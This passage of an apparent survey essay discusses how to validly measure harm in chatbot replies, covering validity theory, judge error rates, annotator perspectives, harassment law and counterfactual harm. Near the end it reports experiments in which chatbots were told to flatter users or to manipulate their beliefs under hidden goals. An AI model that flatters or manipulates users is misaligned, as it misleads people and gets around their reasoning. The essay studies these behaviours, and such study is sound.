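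Content validity is how well a procedure covers the important parts of a construct and leaves out everything else. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 prompts that an earlier study had used as harmful requests. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, so a chatbot that gave sensible advice would have looked less safe in that study. The researchers found that answering only one of the ten prompts about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

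Combining different harms in one score can cause a similar problem. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines a public test of chatbot safety that averages many separate judgements into one number. The average measures a single construct only if one underlying dimension explains most of the pattern of passes and failures. If there are several dimensions, two chatbots with the same score may be unsafe in different ways. Hartmann and colleagues make a related complaint that Perspective API gave separate scores for threats, insults and profanity but never made clear how these related to toxicity.

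Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct. Li and colleagues gave each prompt they generated an intended level of harm, and people's ratings later correlated with those levels at 0.59. That is encouraging, but nobody had independently shown that the intended levels were right. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement between poorly tested measures can give a false sense of security. Two programs that predict reoffending will tend to agree if both count arrests instead of crimes, and both will miss crimes that never led to an arrest. Two panels of crowdworkers could likewise agree because neither includes anyone the replies would hurt.

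The other half of the test is discriminant validity, which requires measures of different things to differ as much as the things themselves do. Offensiveness and hatefulness overlap, but a crude joke can offend people without expressing hatred, and someone can call for a group's expulsion in polite language. Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, showed invented social media posts to 2,622 people in Germany and the United States, who rated each post for both qualities on five-point scales. The two ratings correlated at 0.79 in Germany and 0.89 in the United States, which means, after squaring, that they shared about 62 and 79 percent of their variation.

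This could mean that people hardly distinguish the two words when they fill in a form, or it could result from the choice of posts. Only 2 percent of American ratings and 5 percent of German ones put "Women are just different from men" in the top two categories for hatefulness, compared with 83 and 87 percent for "Women should be killed". With posts this different, ratings of offence and hatred would rise together even if people distinguished carefully between them in subtler cases. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would need posts that are crude but friendly, or courteous but hateful. Until then, an evaluator shouldn't use ratings of one quality as if they measured the other.

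*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) combines the convergent and discriminant checks. If benchmarks measure separate kinds of harm, models' scores for fraud on two different benchmarks should agree more closely than their scores for fraud and hate speech on the same benchmark. Only four of ten harm categories passed this test, each by a small margin. For the other six, the choice of benchmark seems to affect scores at least as much as the kind of harm does. The result is exploratory because the researchers matched categories by name, and two benchmarks may use the same name for different things.

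Predictive validity is how well a score predicts outcomes outside the scoring procedure that should be related to the construct. The health-care software failed this test because Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not in similar health. For chatbots, an evaluator could look at complaints. If replies like the one about the driving test hurt people, and raters recognize such replies, users who receive flagged replies should complain more often than other users. If they don't, the definition or the ratings may be at fault, though some people who feel humiliated won't complain.

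### Comparing two scores

People usually want harm scores so they can compare chatbots, and the measurement view sets conditions for doing so. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss tests in which people or programs try to provoke bad behaviour, scored by the share of attempts that succeed. They argue that comparing two such scores is meaningful if the scores estimate comparable quantities and each validly measures its own quantity.

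They explain comparability with a medical example. If more patients survive two years on a new treatment than survive three years on an old one, that doesn't show the new treatment is better. They found a published study with a similar problem. It effectively gave one method 392 tries at each harmful request, counting the request as a success if any try worked, and gave its rival one try. The reported success rates were 89 percent for the first method and 31 percent for the second. If a single try has even a 1 percent chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98 percent.

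Validity can fail even if two evaluators use the same judge and the same question, because the judge may make different mistakes about different chatbots. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected score as

E[J] = TPR × E[H] + FPR × (1 − E[H])

where TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags and FPR is the share of harmless ones. In their example, half of each chatbot's replies are harmful and the judge is right 80 percent of the time about both. The scores still come out at 46 and 60 percent. For 100 replies from each chatbot, those figures imply the following counts:

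| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies flagged, out of 50 | 38 | 45 |
| Harmless replies flagged, out of 50 | 8 | 15 |
| Correct verdicts, out of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Total flagged, out of 100 | 46 | 60 |

Chatbot B looks more dangerous only because the judge raises more false alarms about it and misses less of its harm. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar real case, in which automated judges often misclassified one kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, as harmful but rarely made that mistake with other models. They recommend that evaluators report the judge's errors separately for each system.

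### Nobody has seen H

The main objection to this view is that an evaluator can't count false alarms and misses without knowing which replies are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues call the true standard an "oracle" and admit that researchers generally can't consult it. They suggest thinking of it as an expert's ruling on whether a reply breaks a policy, but that ruling is another verdict, with its own errors. Wallach and colleagues also accept that abstract concepts have no directly observable, universally agreed labels to check scores against. A critic could conclude that researchers only compare one J with another, and that H plays no part in the comparison.

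Cronbach and Meehl answered a version of this objection with the history of the thermometer. People first judged heat by touch, and the mercury column interested them because it roughly agreed with what they felt. It then turned out to be better than touch, because different observers got the same reading and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same point on the scale. Physicists eventually explained why heat makes mercury expand. By then people trusted the thermometer over touch, although nobody had ever compared it with temperature itself.

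They also warn against treating one fallible judgement as the truth. In another of their examples, psychologists check a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist rated an easygoing patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter. This rating is no better evidence of rigidity than the test is. If several tests and the psychiatrist broadly agree, it is sensible to conclude that they all measure some common factor.

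An evaluator can argue for a harm score in the same way. Raters' verdicts, users' own reports, complaints and perhaps physical signs of stress can all be wrong, but they tend to be wrong for different reasons, so a shared mistake is less likely when they agree. If the verdicts disagree with everything else, the evaluator has grounds for saying the raters are wrong.

This is a good answer to the objection that H plays no role, but it has limits. A physical theory supported thermometers, and nobody seems to have an equally precise theory of harmful text. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends working out the network before designing any test, and uses reasoning as an example. Psychologists already have a detailed account of how reasoning relates to memory and other abilities, while a designer of harm ratings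 would start from much less.

Partial checks also can't settle what "harmful" should mean. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two psychologists, one who uses "aggressiveness" only for open attacks and one who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test is valid may convince the first that it isn't. Similarly, suppose interviews show that flagged replies upset nobody but led several users into bad decisions. This would count against the raters if harm means distress, but in their favour if it means damage to someone's interests. Jacobs and Wallach say that such disputes are about values, and that people should argue about them openly instead of hiding them in the mathematics.

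### Whether harm must cause the verdict

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, argue that validity requires more than a pattern of agreement. They say that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A mercury thermometer is valid in this sense because higher temperatures make the mercury rise.

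The demand limits what outside ratings can measure. A verdict could be a valid measure of a reply's wording, because a slur in the reply can cause a rater to flag it. But the humiliation of the user with the driving test can't cause the verdict of a rater who never meets that user; the reply causes both. On the strict account, the verdict would not measure the user's distress even if the two always matched. A verdict given before a user falls ill from bad medical advice couldn't measure the illness either. The user's own report could measure distress, because distress can make people say they are distressed.

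Freiesleben rejects the causal account for AI capabilities, partly because it is unclear whether a language model has reasoning as a real internal attribute or only behaves as if it does. That reason is weaker here, since people do feel distress. Freiesleben also reports Borsboom's complaint that nomological networks give a word a meaning without showing that the word refers to anything real. This complaint seems more serious for "harmfulness" in general than for distress, because "harmfulness" may be a label for many unrelated things.

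Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *Valid for What?*, points out that the causal demand rules out indirect measures, though many philosophers accept them, and argues that it is too vague. If every difference in the attribute must affect the result, and nothing else may affect it, no psychological test passes, since mood and motivation always influence scores a little. If only some differences need to have some effect, far too many things pass. A customer service department's overtime bill would be a valid measure of hurt, because hurtful replies lead to complaints and complaints lead to overtime.

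Larroulet Philippi concludes that nobody can judge a measure's validity without knowing its purpose. Raters who wrongly flag 35 harmless replies and miss 35 harmful ones still get the total number of harmful replies right. A company could therefore use their verdicts to estimate how often its chatbot causes harm, but could not safely use them to decide which replies to block.

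## The view that the experience of those affected decides

The measurement view leaves open what makes a reply harmful, which a company needs to know if it wants to block harmful replies. One answer is that a reply is harmful because of its effect on the recipient. On this view, a panel that passed the remark about the driving test as banter was mistaken if the remark humiliated the user, and a panel that flagged it was mistaken if the user laughed. A panel's verdict is then at best a substitute for the recipient's experience.

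Researchers often use rater verdicts even when they are interested in the recipient's feelings. In *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, Sang and Stanton (2021) drew on 98 existing definitions of hate speech and seven interviews to write a questionnaire, which included the statement "This post results in mental distress to the target". The 170 people who filled it in had only the post as evidence, so they had to guess whether it distressed the target.

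### A message, a context and a reader

Berezin and colleagues have worked this view out in unusual detail. They say that a text is never toxic by itself. Only an event can be toxic, and they write an event as

e_a = (x, C, a)

where x is the message, C is the context and a is the audience, which can be one reader, a subgroup or a community. Context includes the rest of the conversation, the setting, what the people involved know and expect, their culture's conventions, and their history with each other. The driving-test remark is one event when it comes from a chatbot and another when it comes from a sister who failed four times herself.

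Each event gets two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, ν(e_a), is how strongly the audience perceives the message as breaking the relevant norms. The second, σ(e_a), is how much stress the audience feels because of the way it interprets the message. Only stress that the message causes counts, so an evaluator would have to separate the hurt of the chatbot's remark from the hurt of failing the test. A function g then combines the two numbers into a toxicity score for that audience:

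τ(e_a) = g(ν(e_a), σ(e_a))

Berezin and colleagues don't specify g, but they require that it never fall when either number rises and that it be zero when either number is zero. They suggest multiplying the numbers or taking the smaller one. The two methods can rank replies differently. Suppose one reply is a glaring breach that causes mild stress (ν = 0.9, σ = 0.3) and another is moderate on both counts (ν = 0.5, σ = 0.5). The first is slightly worse if the numbers are multiplied (0.27 against 0.25), but the second is worse if the smaller number is taken (0.5 against 0.3). Taking the smaller number also assumes that 0.5 means the same amount on both scales, and it's unclear what would make half a breach equal to half a unit of stress.

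Under the zero rule, the hostile message in Chinese scores zero for a recipient who can't read it, no matter how much the sender meant to hurt them. If a friend who knows Chinese reads it over the recipient's shoulder, that is a second event, which may score highly. The framework also allows toxicity without hostility, as when someone makes a flirtatious joke in good faith and the recipient finds it inappropriate and stressful.

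When a message has several audiences, Berezin and colleagues propose a weighted average as one way to combine their scores:

T(x, C, A) = Σ w_a τ(e_a), where the weights w_a add up to 1

Suppose 100 people read a forum post that mocks a religious minority. Five belong to the minority, and the post scores 0.8 for each of them and 0.02 for each of the other 95. With equal weights, its overall score is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.059. The framework permits extra weight for vulnerable or targeted readers, and if those five get half the total weight, the score rises to 0.41. The readers' experiences are the same in both calculations, so something other than experience has to justify the weights.

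A private conversation with a chatbot avoids this problem because it has only one reader. But an evaluator who tests the chatbot before release has no real reader to ask. Berezin and colleagues say such evaluators must at least state whose reaction they are estimating.

The framework's two numbers are σ, which represents a feeling, and ν, which represents a judgement about norms. A rater or a classifier could help estimate ν, but only by predicting how the recipient would see the message.

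### Keeping every rater's answer

Perspectivism is a related position that objects to reducing many raters' labels to one "correct" label. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) propose two versions in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*. In the weak version, researchers collect many opinions about each item and may still combine them at the end. In the strong version, they keep all the labels while training and testing a model. *Designing NLP Systems That Adapt to Diverse Worldviews* (2024) also describes a "radical" version, with a separate model for each rater.

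The difference shows in the mathematics, which Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, set out in a survey of the field. Older models, like the formula Y = μ + ε, assume one true label for each item i, written z_i, and predict rater j's label, y_ij, from it:

p(y_ij | z_i, a_j)

Here a_j describes the rater's tendency to make errors. Many perspectivist models have no hidden label, and predict each rater's answer from a representation of the text, h_i, and one of the rater, e_j:

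p(y_ij | h_i, e_j)

If Ana calls a joke offensive and Ben doesn't, at least one of them is wrong under the older kind of model. The newer kind is designed to predict both answers, and both can count as valid for the people who gave them.

This supports the experience view only if the raters are reporting experiences. Basile and colleagues also recommend perspectivism for medicine, where they cite a kappa of only 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides. A doctor's grade is a judgement about the slide rather than a report of a feeling, and two conflicting grades aren't both right just because each doctor is sincere. Likewise, a rater who misreads a word can sincerely give a wrong answer to "Is this post hateful?" But the rater is the person best placed to answer a question such as "Did this offend you?" *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023) separates this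 first-person offence from the offence that raters predict other people would feel.

An annotator who honestly reports offence may not be the person the output affects. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) draws on earlier work that describes annotators as intermediaries who read on behalf of the intended recipient. A dataset can preserve every annotator's reactions without including any from the user who failed the driving test.

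Fleisig and colleagues sympathize with perspectivism but complain that its supporters rarely say which disagreements are acceptable. People can reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". Someone has to draw a similar line for "toxic", and if researchers don't do it openly, the line will depend on the labels they happen to collect.

### What targeted groups know

Another argument for listening to the people affected is that they notice things others miss. Suppose a chatbot calls a wheelchair user "inspirational" for buying groceries. A rater may see a compliment, while the user recognizes the low expectations that disabled people often face.

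Fleisig and colleagues use this idea to separate two meanings of "bias". A rater whose answers are far from the average is statistically biased. But if that rater belongs to the affected community and understands the post better than the other raters do, the average answer may be the prejudiced one. Fleisig and colleagues therefore want researchers to treat lived experience as expertise, much like medical training when labelling X-rays.

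The argument is about knowledge more than feeling. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) makes this explicit by using only test posts that a reader with direct experience of the targeted group would plausibly understand differently, "not merely more sensitively". Raters also had to write at least 50 words explaining each label. Other people can examine a written explanation, unlike a feeling of humiliation, and can sometimes learn from it what they had missed.

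The staffing of *ALTO* (2026), a collection of online abuse against women in Africa and the Levant, also suggests that annotators' verdicts count because of their expertise. For each language, the researchers recruited two annotators and one expert through local civil society organizations and trained all three. The expert settled disagreements, but there would have been none to settle if the standard were each annotator's own hurt. Before annotation began, the researchers also taught annotators how to limit trauma, because this abuse can distress even people who know it well.

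*ModelCitizens* (2025) found that outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian raters did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. If members of targeted groups were simply easier to upset, they should have given the higher ratings in every case. Where insiders gave lower ratings, they may have recognized friendly uses of language that outsiders took for abuse. They may also have grown used to real abuse, and the ratings alone can't separate these explanations.

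Affected people's knowledge can also be incomplete or unevenly shared. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), disabled participants said that written explanations helped them notice subtle ableism they had overlooked. One participant from the autism community said, "It defined language that always bothered me, but I couldn't explain why". Others apparently had neither felt bothered nor recognized the ableism before reading the explanations. Members of a group may also disagree with each other. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of slurs that communities have reclaimed, criticizes researchers who compare insiders with outsiders as if all insiders thought alike.

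If targeted groups have authority because of what they know, their verdicts are better evidence of harm, but they can still be wrong, and others can learn to recognize the same harms. This fits the measurement view well. Their experience decides whether an output is harmful only if their authority comes from what they feel, and in that case training could not let an outsider take their place.

### Thin skins, thick skins and fair criticism

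One objection is that some people are unusually sensitive. A user might feel humiliated whenever a chatbot corrects their spelling and regard every correction as disrespectful. Both ν and σ would then be high, so the framework would give a polite correction a high toxicity score. Berezin and colleagues can reply that a score doesn't settle what anyone should do, since they separate measurement from enforcement. That is a fair reason to record the user's distress, but a less convincing defence of the word "harmful", because a developer who treated high scores as faults to fix would end up with a chatbot that couldn't correct spelling.

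People can also pretend to be hurt, for instance to get a rival's posts removed. This objection is easier to answer, because on this view harm depends on the experience, so a false complaint creates no harm. But false complaints still make harm difficult to measure in practice. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2023) presented an earlier version of their theory in *On the definition of toxicity in NLP*, where they suggested using people's negative responses as an easily collected sign of stress. Organized campaigners can produce such responses at will. The later paper warns evaluators not to mistake coordinated reporting for stress, but they would need some way to tell the two apart.

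This view has a more serious problem with people who have grown used to abuse. If a woman who plays online games has heard the same slur every night for years and now feels nothing, σ is 0 and so is the toxicity of the slur for her. Giving her more weight in the average doesn't help, because any weight times zero is zero. On this view, abuse could become harmless to its targets by going on long enough.

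A defender might reply that her body still reacts even if she doesn't notice, which is a question for physiological evidence. A defender could also ask how she would have reacted before she got used to it. That seems sensible, but it replaces her actual experience with the response of a suitable person in suitable conditions, and somebody has to choose both. She may also still know that the slur is abusive and can condemn it, yet it scores zero for her under the framework.

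The last objection is that true and useful remarks can hurt. The chatbot might tell the user, politely and correctly, that they failed because they drove through a red light. Berezin and colleagues answer that stress without a perceived breach of norms scores zero, and they call such cases "necessary but non-toxic discomfort". This works if the user accepts that the criticism is fair, but a user who regards all criticism as an insult perceives a breach, which raises the score.

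The 2023 version handled this better because it defined toxicity as causing stress by contradicting "accepted morality and norms". Polite and accurate criticism would therefore not count as toxic, however badly one person took it. The later version refers to the norms that the audience perceives as broken, though it also lets evaluators use published rules for that part of the measurement. Evaluators who do so can protect fair criticism, but then the verdict no longer depends only on the recipient's experience.

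### How courts use both

Courts already combine experience with a public standard. Teresa Harris was a manager at an equipment rental company in Tennessee, where the president, Charles Hardy, repeatedly insulted her in front of other employees with remarks such as "You're a woman, what do you know." He also threw things on the ground and asked her and other women to pick them up. When she complained, he promised to stop, but he started again within weeks, so she quit and sued.

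The trial court accepted that Hardy had offended Harris and would have offended a reasonable woman, but it ruled against her because it didn't think the conduct was severe enough to damage her psychological wellbeing. In *Harris v. Forklift Systems, Inc.* (1993), the Supreme Court of the United States unanimously rejected the requirement of psychological harm and sent the case back. It held that a workplace is legally abusive if a reasonable person would find it hostile or abusive and the victim also perceives it that way. Courts decide this by considering all the circumstances, including how frequent and severe the conduct was, whether it was threatening or humiliating, and whether it interfered with work.

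Justice Scalia joined the decision but thought "abusive" was vague and that adding "objectively" did not make it clearer. In his view, the test left the matter to "virtually unguided juries", though he knew of no better one. His complaint would also apply to raters who must decide what "harmful" means without guidelines. But jurors can hear from the person who was harassed and learn about months of events before they give a verdict, while the typical rater sees one reply.

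British law has a similar structure. Under section 26 of the *Equality Act 2010*, unwanted conduct related to a characteristic such as race, sex or disability is harassment if its purpose or effect is to violate someone's dignity or to create a hostile, degrading or offensive environment for them. To decide whether conduct had that effect, courts must consider the person's perception, the other circumstances, and whether it is reasonable for the conduct to have that effect (section 26(4)).

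Courts treat perception and reasonableness as separate requirements rather than balancing all three factors. The barrister Craig Ludlow, in *s.26 Harassment*, describes a 2019 case in which a teacher with dyspraxia felt harassed by a headteacher's remarks about his difficulty with handwriting. The employment tribunal accepted that the remarks were unwanted but thought it unreasonable to treat them as harassment. On appeal, the teacher argued that reasonableness was only one of three factors. The appeal judge disagreed and called it "effectively determinative".

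Perception is just as necessary. In *Greasley-Adams v Royal Mail Group Limited*, heard on appeal in 2023, colleagues of a driver with Asperger's syndrome had made disparaging comments about him behind his back. He learned of the comments only when his employer investigated complaints that two of the colleagues had made against him. The driver argued that the comments could violate his dignity before he knew about them. The judge rejected this, saying, "If there is no awareness, there can be no perception." She also upheld the tribunal's finding that it wasn't reasonable for the comments to count as harassment once he learned of them through a proper investigation.

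The judge's point about awareness matches Berezin and colleagues' treatment of the unreadable insult, while the point about the investigation protects people who give honest criticism. The legal tests also exclude complaints from oversensitive people, because the hurt must be reasonable. They do little for someone so used to abuse that they no longer recognise it. The British Act offers one way to address this, because conduct intended to violate someone's dignity can be harassment even if it doesn't have that effect. Berezin and colleagues' score has no equivalent, since a sender's intentions matter only if they change how the audience responds.

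Legislators can also choose a test that doesn't depend on the victim's feelings. Baroness Hale has said that conduct may be harassment under another British law, the Protection from Harassment Act 1997, even if it caused no alarm or distress.

### Asking the user and a panel

An evaluation modelled on *Harris* and section 26(4) would ask the user, soon after the conversation, whether the reply felt insulting or humiliating. It would then show a panel the whole conversation and ask whether someone in the user's position could reasonably take the reply that way. The panel would need members who know how the relevant group hears such remarks. Without them, it might miss an unfamiliar insult and judge the user oversensitive. Evaluators could record the panel's answer before and after showing it the user's explanation, to see whether the explanation changed the answer.

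Suppose 1,000 users each rate one reply, with these invented results:

| | Panel: reasonable to feel humiliated | Panel: not reasonable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User felt humiliated | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| User did not | 50 | 880 | 930 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

The users' answers alone give a score of 7 percent, and the panel's alone give 9 percent. The legal pattern counts only the 40 replies that meet both conditions, or 4 percent. The other two groups are still worth investigating. The 30 replies that only users flagged may include some flagged by oversensitive users, but also insults that the panel didn't understand. The 50 that only the panel flagged may include replies to users who found them funny and to users who have heard worse so often that they no longer react.

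Evaluators would also have to look beyond single replies, because *Harris* requires conduct to be severe or pervasive, and one offensive remark usually isn't enough. A chatbot that condescends slightly to the same user every day might pass every check of an individual reply. But courts set a demanding standard partly because they hold people liable, and a developer deciding how to improve a chatbot could reasonably act on conduct that is milder or less frequent.

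The user's answer is hard to collect. Before release, evaluators would need volunteers who use the chatbot for things they care about, since someone who only pretends to have failed a driving test has little reason to feel humiliated. After release, they could ask real users, but Berezin and colleagues warn against turning the measurement of stress into continuous surveillance. The panel's judgment is easier to collect, but it is still a rater verdict, and evaluators would have to check it like any other.

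The two questions work better for offence than for other kinds of harm. A user who receives confident but wrong advice about a medicine may feel grateful for it and would truthfully say that nothing in the conversation was upsetting.

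## The view that harm lies in consequences, felt or unfelt

If an AI recommends the wrong medicine, the medicine harms the user even if the user is grateful for the advice and never regrets following it. Many people would therefore say that a reply is harmful if it leaves someone worse off, whatever that person feels or a panel of raters says. On this view, the user and every rater can all be wrong about whether a reply is harmful.

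### Harm and offence

The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed a well-known version of this view while asking what the criminal law may forbid. In *Harm to Others* (1984), he defines harm as a setback to someone's interests, meaning things the person has a stake in, such as health, savings and reputation. For legal purposes the setback must also wrong the person, so a shopkeeper's loss of customers to a fair competitor doesn't count. *Offense to Others* (1985) covers disgust, shame, annoyance and other states people dislike. Feinberg thinks offence is usually less serious than harm. He says lawmakers should consider, before banning offensive conduct, how intense and lasting the offence is, how easily people can avoid it, and whether only unusually sensitive people would feel it.

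By this standard, the remark about the driving test offends the user, but it harms them only if it damages something they have a stake in. It might do that if they gave up on driving and lost a job that required a licence. Severe distress can also become a harm, for instance by keeping someone from sleeping or working.

Thomas Nagel's essay *Death* (1970) describes a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back, and whom other people despise while being polite to his face. He never finds out and never suffers for it. If only experience counted, nothing bad would have happened to him. Nagel rejects this because he thinks people are unhappy to discover a betrayal because it was already bad for them.

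A chatbot could put someone in the same position by passing their private confessions to colleagues, who laugh about them and never mention it. The user would report no distress, and a rater who saw only the chatbot's side of the conversation would find nothing to flag. (The judge in *Greasley-Adams* was applying a statute that requires perception, so she did not have to decide whether the unknown remarks were bad for the driver.)

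### Worse off than what?

Anyone who defines harm by its consequences has to say what they are comparing. The usual answer is the counterfactual account, on which an event harms a person if they would have been better off without it. If W stands for how well the person's life goes overall, then

harm = W(without the event) − W(with the event)

On this view, an output harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, even if they are better off than before. Suppose a patient's health is 40 on an invented 100-point scale. The patient follows a chatbot's poor advice and recovers to 55, but would otherwise have seen a doctor and recovered to 70. The advice therefore did 15 points of harm. The patient experiences only the rise from 40 to 55 and may well give the advice five stars.

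The main difficulty is what philosophers call preemption, where a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. Suppose the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose to a user who would otherwise have found the same dose on a forum. The user would have been poisoned either way, so the formula gives zero and the chatbot apparently did no harm. The forum post did no harm either, because the user never read it.

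Derek Parfit replies in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that two acts may harm someone together even if neither makes a difference alone, because the person would have been fine if both had been different. He counts only the smallest group of acts for which this is true, which excludes irrelevant bystanders. This explains how the user can have been harmed, though it does so by including a forum post the user never saw. A defender could instead accept that the chatbot made no difference but hold that it was still at fault for giving dangerous advice. Fault and harm would then need separate scores.

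### Verdicts as forecasts

A rater who marks medical advice as harmful is predicting that some users will follow it and be worse off. For a single piece of advice, the prediction has two parts:

expected harm = P(user follows the advice) × average loss to a user who follows it

A pharmacist can estimate how much harm a wrong dose would do. Estimating how many users would take it requires evidence about what users do. An ordinary rater may have neither the pharmacist's knowledge nor this evidence, but evaluators can check the rater's forecast against expert knowledge beforehand and against outcomes afterwards.

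Most safety tests are not designed to make such forecasts. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 170, or 81 percent, cover only risks the designers had defined in advance, while just two look for unanticipated harms. A rater working on one of the 170 can judge every listed risk accurately and still have no way to report an unlisted one.

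The review also found that 166 of the tests, or 79 percent, rely mainly or entirely on the share of replies that pass or fail. Under this measure, a reply that could kill someone counts the same as one that could waste their time. Only 36 tests grade severity, and only 14 of those include a principled reason for their grades.

Yu and colleagues suggest a partial correction, which takes account of how often real users ask for each kind of dangerous content:

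estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 percent of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1 percent of those about hate, so it failed about twice as often on hate. Requests involving hate were also nearly three times as common in a large collection of real conversations. If the model refuses real requests as often as test prompts, it would fail to refuse an estimated 1 request about self-harm and 7 about hate in every 100,000 requests overall. These figures estimate how often people receive such replies, not how badly anyone gets hurt, and one reply that encourages self-harm could easily do more damage than seven hateful ones.

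For dangerous instructions, the people at risk may never see the reply. Someone who asks a chatbot how to make a poison may be delighted with the answer, and the victim's experience comes too late to help an evaluator. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, complain that evaluators use people mainly as outside judges of a model's replies. They want researchers to measure what people can do with the model. Their measure, harmful capability uplift, is a ratio:

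U = performance of people with the AI / performance of people without it

The people without the AI still get search engines and other ordinary tools. A third condition, in which the AI works alone, shows whether the person contributes anything. If 5 in 100 novices complete a task with ordinary tools and 20 in 100 complete it with the chatbot, U is 4. A value of 1 means the chatbot adds nothing.

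The ratio is a counterfactual comparison, so backup causes affect it too. If evaluators counted rival chatbots as ordinary tools, every company might find an uplift close to 1, even though people with any of the chatbots could do far more damage than people with none. Vaccaro and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each model with documents, search engines and common software. Their approach is close to Parfit's advice to consider the acts together.

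A ratio can still mislead. U is also 4 if success rises from 20 in 100 people to 80, but the chatbot then helps 60 more people succeed instead of 15. If nobody succeeds without the AI and somebody does with it, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has made a new kind of harm possible, but in a small study it could also happen by chance.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they have to use a safe substitute task and show that success on it predicts success on the dangerous one. The result is still a forecast, but it is based on what people managed to do rather than on how the instructions look to a rater.

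### Flattery that users rate highly

If harm is a matter of consequences, users' own ratings can also be wrong. The clearest evidence comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. (Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had reported two of the three in an earlier version with the same title.)

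In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own life and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply that took their side or didn't.

Across the three experiments, people rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. Those who received flattering replies were also 10 to 28 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, with the smallest drop in the live conversations. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those who had received critical replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had been flattered.

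In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a person had written the advice they received and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed AI less and rated its advice lower, but its flattery influenced them just as much.

It is less clear how much harm this causes. The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so critical replies may explain some of the gap, by making people contrite or annoying them into giving low ratings. The researchers measured intentions, not whether anyone later apologized or lost a friend. Refusing to apologize is also a mistake only if the person was in the wrong. For the imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues relied on a Reddit community to judge this, so their study casts doubt on users' verdicts while depending on another group's. For the live conversations, they deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants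 may have been right not to apologize.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one model. They first tested each version on factual questions while a simulated user pushed for a wrong answer. A version told to put accuracy first scored 81.9 percent, the ordinary version 59.6 percent, and a strongly flattering version 8.7 percent. Then about 400 people used the four versions, half to discuss policy and half to improve emails they had written. These participants rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

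A developer who relied on those ratings would drop the version that was best at resisting false claims. But the flattering versions didn't detectably worsen the final emails, and people changed their opinions about equally often whichever version they used. Each study had only around 50 people per version, so the researchers could have missed modest effects, and another language model graded the emails. Still, the results suggest that a chatbot's faults on a test don't necessarily leave its users worse off.

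### Influence on beliefs and choices

Manipulation changes what users think, perhaps without their noticing, whereas flattery confirms it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of harm. Process harm occurs whenever a chatbot tries to get around someone's ability to reason, for example by frightening them. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt works and the new belief or choice is bad for the person. A strict follower of Feinberg might call a failed attempt a wrong rather than a harm, unless people have an interest in being left to reason for themselves.

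The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using the company's Gemini 3 Pro. Participants stated a view on a policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some then talked to a chatbot with a hidden goal, and others read cards with one-sided arguments. Afterwards the researchers recorded whether participants had changed their minds and gave them chances to act on their views, such as signing a petition or staking a small bonus on an investment.

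In the policy conversations, the chatbot used a manipulative technique in 30.3 percent of replies when instructed to do so and in 8.8 percent when given only the goal. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, with no detectable difference between them. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. Judging the danger by counting manipulative sentences would therefore have been a poor way to predict who changed their mind.

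Participants also rated the chatbot as less helpful and less knowledgeable on health, where it influenced them least, than on investments or policy. This comparison suggests that a high rating isn't evidence that a chatbot left someone's choices unchanged, though it doesn't show whether people noticed when they were being manipulated. Because the funds and supplements were fictitious, Akbulut and colleagues could show that people chose differently but not that they chose worse.

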